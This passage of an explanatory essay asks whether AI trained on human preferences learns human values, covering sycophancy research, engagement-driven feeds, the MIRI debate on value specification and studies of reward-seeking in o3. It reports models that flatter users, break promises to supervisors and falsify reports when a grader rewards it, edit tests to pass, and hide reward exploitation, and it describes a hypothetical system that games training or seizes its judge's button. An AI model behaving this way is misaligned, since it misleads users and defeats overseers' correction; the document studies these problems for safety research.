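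The smoker is a harder case because nobody assigned him a goal. Suppose that each morning he can ask the shop to refuse him cigarettes that evening. If he asks every morning and tries to get round the ban every evening, most people would conclude that he wants to quit, because he makes the request when he is calm and has no craving. Someone else might insist that he wants to smoke, as he shows every evening, and that his morning requests only reflect what he thinks he ought to want. Both sides could agree on everything he will ever do and say and still disagree about whether to sell him the cigarettes.

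## Do choices and values come apart in practice?

If cases like the smoker's were rare, developers could train on people's choices, accept a few mistakes, and ignore the planner-reward theorem. Whether they can do so depends on how often people's choices conflict with their values in ordinary data, and on what happens when a company trains a system to win approval.

The cause of a conflict between choices and values matters as much as its frequency. The novelist may click on the praise because she is in a hurry, or because she doesn't realise that the chatbot praises everyone. A developer can fix that by giving her more time or more information. But if she would still click on it after a day's thought, knowing that it is flattery, the developer can't learn how much she values honesty by collecting her preferences in a better way. Only conflicts that remain after people have had enough time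 and information are evidence of a problem with preferences themselves, rather than with how they were collected.

### Is the dog large, or does it break the rule?

Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs, and the owner wants software to check photographs of tenants' pets. The cheap way to train it is to ask people whether each dog is large and then apply the rule automatically. The owner could also show people the rule and ask whether each dog breaks it. Since the rule is only about size, the two sets of answers should match.

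*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that reporting an item's features is not equivalent to judging whether it breaks a rule. The study used four invented codes covering office clothes, school meals, dogs in apartments and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. For each code, the researchers used 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people said which features each item had, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three banned features. Another twenty people read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

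People found fewer violations when they knew they were judging whether something was a violation. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothes and comments. The two groups differed most on borderline cases. They gave significantly different verdicts on 63% of the meals where at least a fifth of the feature group disagreed with the rest.

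The people judging features might have lacked context, so the researchers told another group what the assessment was for (with the dogs, whether they would be out of place in small indoor spaces), but the gap remained. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt. A tenant may lose her pet if someone wrongly finds a violation, which is worse than having her dog wrongly described as large. This resembles the hospital's trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, a person should find a violation only when she is more than 75% sure. If she is 60% sure, she would call the dog large but let it stay. The study didn't measure how sure people were, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

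Because the feature labels were too harsh, classifiers trained on them predicted too many violations. Using these labels reduced accuracy as much as adding errors to 20–40% of the labels or throwing away at least half of the training data. For the forum comments, training a small model on verdicts instead of features raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and switching to a larger model raised it by only 2.1%.

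The experiment shows how much people's answers depend on the question they are asked. It doesn't show that preferences are a poor guide to values, because neither group was reporting a preference. When the researchers asked only about the dog's size, an annotator who cared about fairness to tenants had no way to express it, and more time to study the photograph wouldn't have helped. Asking about the rule did help, if the owner wants leniency. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically. Their participants were also online workers applying made-up rules to strangers' dogs, and they might have been stricter about dogs living next door to them.

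### What people ask for and what they pick

The chatbot data offer a more direct comparison of choices and values. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) first asked 1,500 people how important it was that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. The same people then talked to chatbots about subjects they chose. They rated opening replies from up to four models and continued with their favourite. Afterwards they rated that model on the same qualities, and rated how much each quality had influenced their choice.

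The survey answers poorly predicted the reasons people gave later. People who rated safety as very important in the survey were not much more likely than others to say that it had influenced their choice of model. Rodemann and colleagues use this gap as a motivating example in arguing for training AI on stated principles instead of observed behaviour.

The mismatch between people's survey answers and their later choices is weak evidence that their choices conflict with their values. Kirk and colleagues list several explanations, and some involve no conflict. A woman who cares about safety may have spent her conversations on recipes, where it never came up, or may have found all four replies equally unsafe. She may also have enjoyed arguing with an outspoken model that she wouldn't want as an assistant, or given survey answers that sounded responsible. The average importance of being factual,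 fluent and helpful was also between 86 and 89 out of 100, and a question that nearly everyone answers the same way can't do much to predict how their choices differ. A better test would give people two replies on a subject where safety matters, make one clearly safer, and check whether those who had rated safety highly pick it.

The survey respondents also agree less than they seem to. The open-ended answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read come from this dataset. Truthfulness was the most common request, but most people who asked for it just wrote words like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained what they meant, some wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and others wanted facts that are unpopular or that they thought others were suppressing.

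Suppose three such people ask whether a herbal remedy cures migraine. One wants a summary of the clinical trials, another wants the trials alongside the herbalists' case, and the third wants to know what doctors are supposedly hiding. Each would call their preferred reply truthful. If a company pools their ratings, their different ideas of truth become hidden context, and the reward model learns a compromise. More time and information might change some minds, but people can think hard and still trust different authorities. Writing "be truthful" into a set of principles would raise the same problem, because the company would still have to decide which idea of truth it meant.

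Other requests conflicted. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Many answers also included conditions, such as that the AI should never sound human unless someone asks it to, which people can't express by clicking on one of two replies.

These were quick answers, about 40 words long on average, and people may leave out things they take for granted. The two human coders agreed only moderately on which values an answer contained (kappa = 0.49). But separate evidence suggests that most disagreement in preference data is real. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public datasets in which annotators disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and plain mistakes accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements. People therefore seem to have wanted different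 things in over a fifth of all examples.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 of the conversations. Only 12 replies made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Twice, a user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases are only anecdotal evidence, but they show how a person who wants the truth can reward a falsehood, because she can't choose a reply for its accuracy if she doesn't know which one is accurate. A user who was an expert on Italian comics could recognize errors, and kept testing the model until it made something up. But information doesn't help everyone. Another user, who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda.

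### Twenty-one reasons for liking an answer

Some evidence suggests that people's choices are fairly orderly. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, along with the user's pick from each pair, and asked for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 different reasons. They merged similar ones and dropped any group that applied to less than 1% of the comparisons, which left 21 categories. A comparison could fall into more than one category, and the most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), concision (15%) and relevance (15%).

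Vodrahalli and colleagues report that the 21 categories cover more than 89%, but they variously describe this as a percentage of the variation between individuals, the 4,469 reasons, and the dataset. The counts of reasons they list for the categories add up to 2,752, or 62% of the total, so the 89% figure probably means that at least one category applies to that share of the comparisons. It is unlikely to refer to the variation between individuals, because the analysis pools everyone's votes and doesn't track individuals across votes.

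Nobody asked the original voters for their reasons. Fifty other people looked at some of the comparisons and chose from a list of possible explanations. They selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time. This shows that the explanations are plausible, but it is weak evidence that they were the voters' actual reasons, since Wu's participants readily explained choices they hadn't made.

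Most of the categories describe good writing. Accuracy comes closest to being a value, and a few of the rarer categories include replies that show empathy or acknowledge several points of view. No category is about honesty, fairness or avoiding harm, but the method made such categories unlikely. The instructions asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons, and more than a third of the conversations were about engineering, technology or computing, where users have little occasion to choose a reply for its kindness.

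Even so, the study suggests that people's choices when using chatbots often follow qualities they would happily defend if asked. For example, a programmer who picks the clear, correct answer isn't acting against their values. Separating the reasons behind people's choices also gives developers more control over how a model responds. When Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model only on comparisons that concision had apparently decided, its replies became about 60% shorter.

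Even if most choices are harmless, the effects of the few bad ones may not average out. For example, a slight tendency to reward flattery can have a large effect if flattery is an easy way for a model to raise its score.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI discovered this after releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that the update had made the model aim to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

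The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it also thought that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It judged that the update's changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

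OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the new version. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI suspected that several changes had caused the trouble in combination, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes to the model's memory and to how recent its data were. It didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

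The episode does show that ratings of single replies can miss sycophancy, which is a pattern across many replies. When a chatbot calls someone's business plan brilliant, she can't tell whether it would say the same about any plan unless she also sees its replies to bad ones. She could approve of each reply and still be appalled by the pattern. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore look like uninformed preferences. In an earlier post about the update, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

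### Why flattery gets good ratings

GPT-4o's behaviour that April was extreme, but milder flattery is common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models, on average, told 51% of them that they weren't.

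They then measured how such replies affect people. In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the other half got one instructed to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, people in the first group were about one point surer on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

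Cheng and colleagues' 2026 version, published in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and puts the excess of endorsements at 49%.

The live experiment exaggerates the effect of flattery because it compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to find the user's behaviour unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may come from people becoming more contrite after eight rounds of criticism, and some of the difference in ratings from their dislike of being scolded. A third chatbot that weighed both sides would have separated the effects of flattery from those of criticism. The researchers also recorded what people intended to do but didn't check whether anyone apologised.

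People who talked to the flattering chatbot called it objective, fair or honest about as often as the other group did theirs. They thought they were getting candour, so they weren't knowingly giving it up for comfort. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as someone loses trust in a friend whose compliments prove insincere. At the end, the researchers told every participant which version they had talked to. Asking for the ratings again then would have been an easy way to test the idea.

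There is now evidence that training on people's choices can itself make a model more flattering. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. They had trained one version of a small Llama model on all the participants' earlier ratings, and another that also learned from each individual's own ratings. Without knowing which was which, participants talked to both of these, the original model, and a version that had only a written description of the participant.

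On a 100-point scale, people rated the individual trained version 5.8 points above the original and the pooled trained version 4.3 points above it. But the trained versions were more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more likely to act like a friend. Participants favored both traits, and this held after the researchers controlled for the length of the replies.

By a rough estimate, however, people rewarded the trained versions' added detail about twice as much as their added flattery. The trained versions scored about half a point higher on sycophancy, and each point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, or about 1.1 points in all. They also scored 0.46 points higher on concrete and tailored detail, and each point of that went with 4.88 rating points, or about 2.2 in all. The estimate relies on correlations and on another AI model's scores for both traits,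 so it could be some way off. But it fits the view that ratings mostly track real quality and also reward some flattery.

Meanwhile, when participants were shown the description of a good AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Their choices had trained a model toward flattery, but there was no sign that they had come to value flattery.

### Feeds that follow engagement

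Social media companies have far more experience of training on behaviour. Their feeds learn mostly from engagement (what people click, watch and share), and many users say they regret the hours they spend on them. This may be because the companies care more about advertising than about their users. But in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that even a company that wanted only to make its users happy would have this problem if it could observe only engagement.

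In their model, a user has two systems for making decisions, a reflective one that looks ahead and an impulsive one that drives the user to watch the next video. In a simplified version, each good video leaves a man 1 point better off than whatever else he would have done, and each pointless one leaves him 1 point worse off. He means to stop when the good videos run out, but after every video there is a chance p that impulse makes him watch another. On average, he watches p / (1 − p) pointless videos.

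| Feed | Good videos | Chance of impulse winning | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 50% | 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| More compulsive | 5 | 90% | 14 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Better | 13 | 50% | 14 | 13 − 1 = 12 |

The compulsive feed and the better one both raise the user's viewing from 6 videos to 14. A company that counts videos would rate them equally, though the compulsive feed leaves him worse off than if he had never opened the app. More engagement can therefore be good or bad, depending on what the company changed to get it. Other behaviour can be more informative. For example, a man who foresees that he will be up until two in the morning may delete the app, and that decision comes from the reflective system.

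The model and Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of video recommendations show how harm could happen, but not how much there is. To measure it, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In early 2023 they collected tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for about 800 users, along with the newest tweets from accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. The algorithm's choices were also more hostile toward political opponents, and users said that such tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

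Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the newest tweets, but they didn't prefer the political tweets it picked for them. So engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general, but it failed on politics, where an angry reaction is easiest to provoke. People seem to respond to an insult before they have decided whether they wanted to read it.

The researchers also tried ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured tweets from the user's own political side. Someone can calmly and sincerely want to read only people who agree with her, and also think that citizens ought to hear their opponents out. This conflict seems to remain after some reflection, since even her considered answer to "do you want to see this?" leaves out her belief about how people should behave.

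*PRISM-X* compared what chatbot users said they preferred with how they behaved. People's ratings and the amount they would pay for a subscription indicated the same favourite model 72% of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first or how much they wrote to it, matched their stated favourite only 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among four models. A company that treated long conversations as a sign of satisfaction would often misidentify the model people say they prefer.

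### What better questions can do

People would rather tell a company what they want than have the company infer it. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate ways of personalizing a chatbot on usefulness, comfort and control. Methods that rely on explicit judgments averaged 74 out of 100, while those that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits averaged 53.

But asking people what they prefer can also give inconsistent answers. The same participants both rated and ranked the four models after each conversation, and they ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time, even though only the form of the question differed. So when two measures of preference disagree, some of the disagreement is noise rather than a conflict of values.

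The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are identical. It concludes that asking about a preference partly creates it. If so, a longer questionnaire won't always get closer to what a person wanted before being asked.

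Developers can't avoid this problem by having an AI model answer for people either. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant, using their background and their own description of their values. After reading the same conversations, it picked the person's favourite model 40% of the time. Its choices did produce a similar overall popularity ranking of the four models, so simulated users may be good enough for choosing a product but poor evidence of what any one customer cares about.

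The most useful experiment would be to give people more information and time, then see whether their choices still conflict with their values. Researchers could show the novelist what the chatbot said about ten other first chapters, including some terrible ones, and ask her to choose again the next day. If she now picks the criticism, her first click was a mistake that better ways of asking can correct. But she might reasonably decide that she has had a hard week and would like the praise anyway. A model trained on that informed, considered preference would learn to flatter her, even though she still thinks that friends should tell each other the truth.

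## Does a model that knows human values act on them?

A model that flatters the novelist may represent her views on honesty very well. If asked whether a friend should praise a dull chapter just to please its author, it would probably say no and explain why. It would then know her values as a con man knows his victim's, without being guided by them. Researchers disagree about how much this knowledge helps in getting a model to act on those values. Since 2023, much of the debate has been about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

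### What GPT-4 changed

Older writing on AI risk often uses stories about wishes that go wrong. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a man trying to save his mother from a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the wish-granting device hurls her out. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Both wishes leave out nearly everything else the wisher cares about, and nobody knew how to write all of that down for a machine.

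Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made this part of the problem look much easier. He distinguished understanding human values from caring about them, and placed a third ability, "value identification", between the two. It means having a function people can use that takes an outcome and returns a judgment of how good it is. A system that merely understands values may not provide one, because it could lie or stay silent.

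GPT-4 came close to providing one. People could describe an outcome in plain English, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. It also usually did what its users meant rather than what they literally said, so if GPT-4 had controlled the broom, it would probably have stopped when the cauldron was full. Barnett concluded that identifying human values was easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier too. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

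### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken aims

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because developers would have to get all of it into a system's preferences, which accurate prediction doesn't do. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well use them, but it can't be built for other reasons.

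His colleague Rob Bensinger explained that the two might differ so much because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A system that misunderstands people will make bad forecasts about elections and markets, and whatever improves its reasoning about one subject tends to improve its reasoning about others. But indifference to people's welfare need not make a system's election forecasts any worse.

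One participant in the discussion objected that developers can penalise bad conduct in training as reliably as bad predictions. For example, a model that had learned never to lie would be penalised for telling a murderer where his victim was hiding, and would learn the exception.

Bensinger answered with the example of a system whose developers want it to make as much diamond as possible. Suppose training instead leaves it with the aim of calculating digits of pi, and it works out that making diamonds for now will let it calculate more digits in the long run. It then makes as many diamonds as a system with the intended aim would, so the developers see no mistake to correct.

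The objection holds wherever a wrong aim leads to behaviour that somebody can recognise as wrong, which includes much ordinary misconduct. Bensinger's example applies only to a system that plans ahead and understands its own training. It shows that such a system could escape correction, but not how often training would produce one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think getting an AI's aims partly right may help very little. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, argues that people will flourish in a world reshaped by a superintelligence only if flourishing people are part of the outcome it most prefers. For instance, a system that valued conversation but not people might fill the world with chatbots talking to each other.

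*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mainly on whether a system refuses opportunities to go rogue, and that its motives for refusing needn't resemble ours. By the same reasoning, a bank can trust a clerk who would never steal, even if she doesn't care about the bank's future. Developers would then have less to get right, though the system would still have to refuse when going rogue was easy.

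### What the two sides still dispute

Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about what MIRI originally claimed. Barnett quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be hard. He also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares treated learning the right objective and getting a system to pursue it as separate tasks. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his parable insisting that it was about the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want, not about what it could understand. Barnett replied that he had never accused MIRI of doubting a superintelligence's ability to understand.

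The texts support both Barnett's claim that MIRI treated specifying values as a serious difficulty in its own right and MIRI's claim that it never thought specification was enough. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes warns that a system may work out the intended goals and still not pursue them. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well so early, which may explain why they didn't discuss using a language model as the judge.

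The two sides also disagree about how much such a judge would help. Barnett argues that developers now only have to get a system to care about the output of one function, which they can connect to it, rather than about something as complicated as human values. A critic replied that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because language models can take in far more context than a stranger on the phone and answer fast enough to check every decision.

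Yudkowsky objects that a judge has to exist physically. If the judge is a person pressing a button, a powerful system might drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. Barnett expects supervisors to stay in control, because checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one and other AI tools can help. So they disagree largely about whether a judge stays accurate when a more capable system is trying to get high marks from it.

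Another participant pointed out that better knowledge of the world makes both good and bad aims easier to specify. Suppose that "do what is good for people" takes 1,010 bits to specify from scratch and "do whatever gets high marks" takes 1,000. A system that already knows a lot might need only 20 bits for the first and 10 for the second. If training favours simpler aims, with each extra bit halving the probability, the second aim is about a thousand times more likely than the first in both cases. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real model, but the example shows why understanding human values well wouldn't be enough to make a model act on them if it understood the marking scheme equally well.

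### The same score for different reasons

Preference training creates the conditions for this problem, because it rewards a language model for high-scoring replies, whatever aim or habit produced them.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 requests. For 990 of them, the most useful reply also gets the top score, 9 points. The other 10 come from writers who give honest criticism 6 points and flattery 9. A model that aims to help averages 8.97 points, and one that aims to score well averages 9. Both score the same on the first 990 requests, so only the last 10 lead training to favour the model that aims to score well.

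Smaller systems have already learned the wrong thing in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing program whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead. The paper also mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

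They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever process scores its work) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that gives polite answers out of habit isn't reward-seeking, even if politeness scores well. The definition covers models that seek approval as an end in itself and models that seek it to protect some other aim, like the system that makes diamonds for the sake of pi.

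### Teaching o3 what its grader rewards

In one test, a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from late in its training was asked for a random odd number. The request also contained stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Single examples are weak evidence, because researchers pick the striking ones. Models also often treat such text as a possible trap and give the answer they predict the testers hope to see.

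Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore put the information into the model through training. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and textbook pages about what different parties prefer, and trained two copies of the same model on them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a compact way of writing Python lists and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

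grader gap = (rate of compact code when the grader favours it and users don't) − (rate of compact code when users favour it and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy writes compact code 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero. Each copy has to learn what both parties prefer, because a model that had learned only about the grader might write compact code on the assumption that users like it too.

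The researchers applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether it was set against the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed much less across versions. So the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everybody's preferences.

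*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* then replaces coding style with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the task then turns out to be impossible without it. The paper reports in what share of attempts the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
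|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the 9% is the striking figure. The model could keep its word, and mostly did once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

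The model knew it was expected to keep its promises when it broke them. In one attempt, it recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail it if the code didn't pass the tests, and then made the promise and broke it.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to favour a particular party. It usually identified that party, but in three of four tests it showed a model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

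The results come from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The run had no safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that customers used would behave. The researchers also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, so a small gap in another model might only mean that it hadn't learned the documents' content. The experiment also bears only indirectly on human preferences, because the grader in the documents is an automatic code checker rather than a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. A model trained on human ratings has the same incentive to learn what its grader rewards, but this experiment doesn't measure how strongly such a model responds to that incentive.

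### What models state and what they choose

A simpler test for a gap between knowledge and conduct is to ask a model about its values and then give it a choice. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven language models on 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 contexts that each paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. A model first stated how far it agreed with a value in a given context. In a separate test, it chose between two described actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it.

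They report substantial gaps, based on a measure called the F1 score. Averaged over the contexts, it was 0.56 for the best model, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.18 for the worst, GPT-3.5-turbo, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But here the F1 score looks only at the values a model rejects:

F1 = 2 × (rejected both times) / (2 × (rejected both times) + mismatches)

Suppose a model accepts 75 of 100 values in both its statements and its choices, rejects 10 in both, and is inconsistent on 15. Its F1 score for rejections is 20/35, or 0.57, although its statements and choices match 85% of the time. The real models had a similar pattern. Their statements and choices conflicted on only 14–19% of items, so a model's statements usually predicted its choices.

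Two unrelated sets of answers with this many acceptances would match about 71% of the time by chance, so the 85% is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. But some of the mismatches may not be inconsistencies. In one, a model endorsed loyalty in American religious life and then chose to publicly criticise members of its group when it disagreed with them, which many loyal churchgoers would also do.

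The link between the values a model states and the choices it makes is much weaker when values compete. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, wrote 3,000 dilemmas with the help of an AI model. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has faked its test results, but reporting it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. The researchers ranked 16 values by how often a model chose the action each value supported, and compared this with how the model ranked the values when asked directly. The correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices.

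The two studies asked for different kinds of statement, which probably explains part of the difference. Shen and colleagues asked about one value in a particular setting, then offered an action in the same setting. Chiu and colleagues asked general questions, such as whether truthfulness or care matters more. A person might also choose one value in answer to that question and the other when deciding the case of the dying patients.

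Chiu and colleagues also found that the value rankings they inferred from a model's choices were more consistent across contexts than its stated rankings were across wordings. The inferred values helped to predict risky behaviour, including on a separate test of harmful requests. So these models seem to have fairly stable priorities, though asking a model what its priorities are is a poor way to find out.

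In both studies, though, the models only picked an option and did not have to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the task they chose. When choosing between two questions to answer, the models tended to avoid those whose honest answer would be unwelcome. On the researchers' scale, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. This behavior resembles sycophancy but is subtler, because the model can avoid giving an unwelcome answer by choosing a different question.

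The same models preferred questions where they could be very helpful and avoided those where an answer might do harm, which fits what developers train models to do and to say about themselves. More capable models also made more consistent choices. However, consistency is not evidence that the underlying aim is good, since a model that always followed its grader would be consistent too.

### Telling the two apart

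If a model expects a test to reward good behaviour, behaving well doesn't show whether human values guide the model or it only represents them. A more useful experiment would change only the model's beliefs about the grader. If its honesty depends on values, it should stay honest. In the promise-breaking test, such a model would break promises at a low rate in both columns of the table, where the late o3 had rates of 87% and 9%.

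A model that kept its promises out of blind habit would pass that test too, so researchers should also change the facts that matter to the value. If the supervisor releases the model from its promise, it should use the tool. If it made the promise in a different form, such as by agreeing to a written rule, it should still keep it. The model's reply to the novelist should become warmer when her chapter gets better, but not when the model learns that its grader likes praise.

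Researchers can try such tests on models whose aims they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one such model, trained to exploit errors in reward models and to hide that it does so. It is a copy of a model that four research teams had investigated earlier. A test that can't expose this model's aim would be a poor basis for trusting a model whose aim is unknown.

The system that makes diamonds for the sake of pi would pass any behavioural test it recognised as a test. To catch it, researchers would have to look at how it reaches its decisions. Højmark and colleagues describe early work of this kind at Anthropic. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the request didn't mention grading and the model never mentioned it in writing. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing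 the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the representation was affecting what the model did.

Researchers could do the same with honesty. Suppose they suppressed a model's representation of honesty and its replies to the novelist stayed the same. If suppressing its representation of the grader then turned the praise into criticism, they would have good evidence that the model knew what honesty was but praised the novelist to get a higher score.
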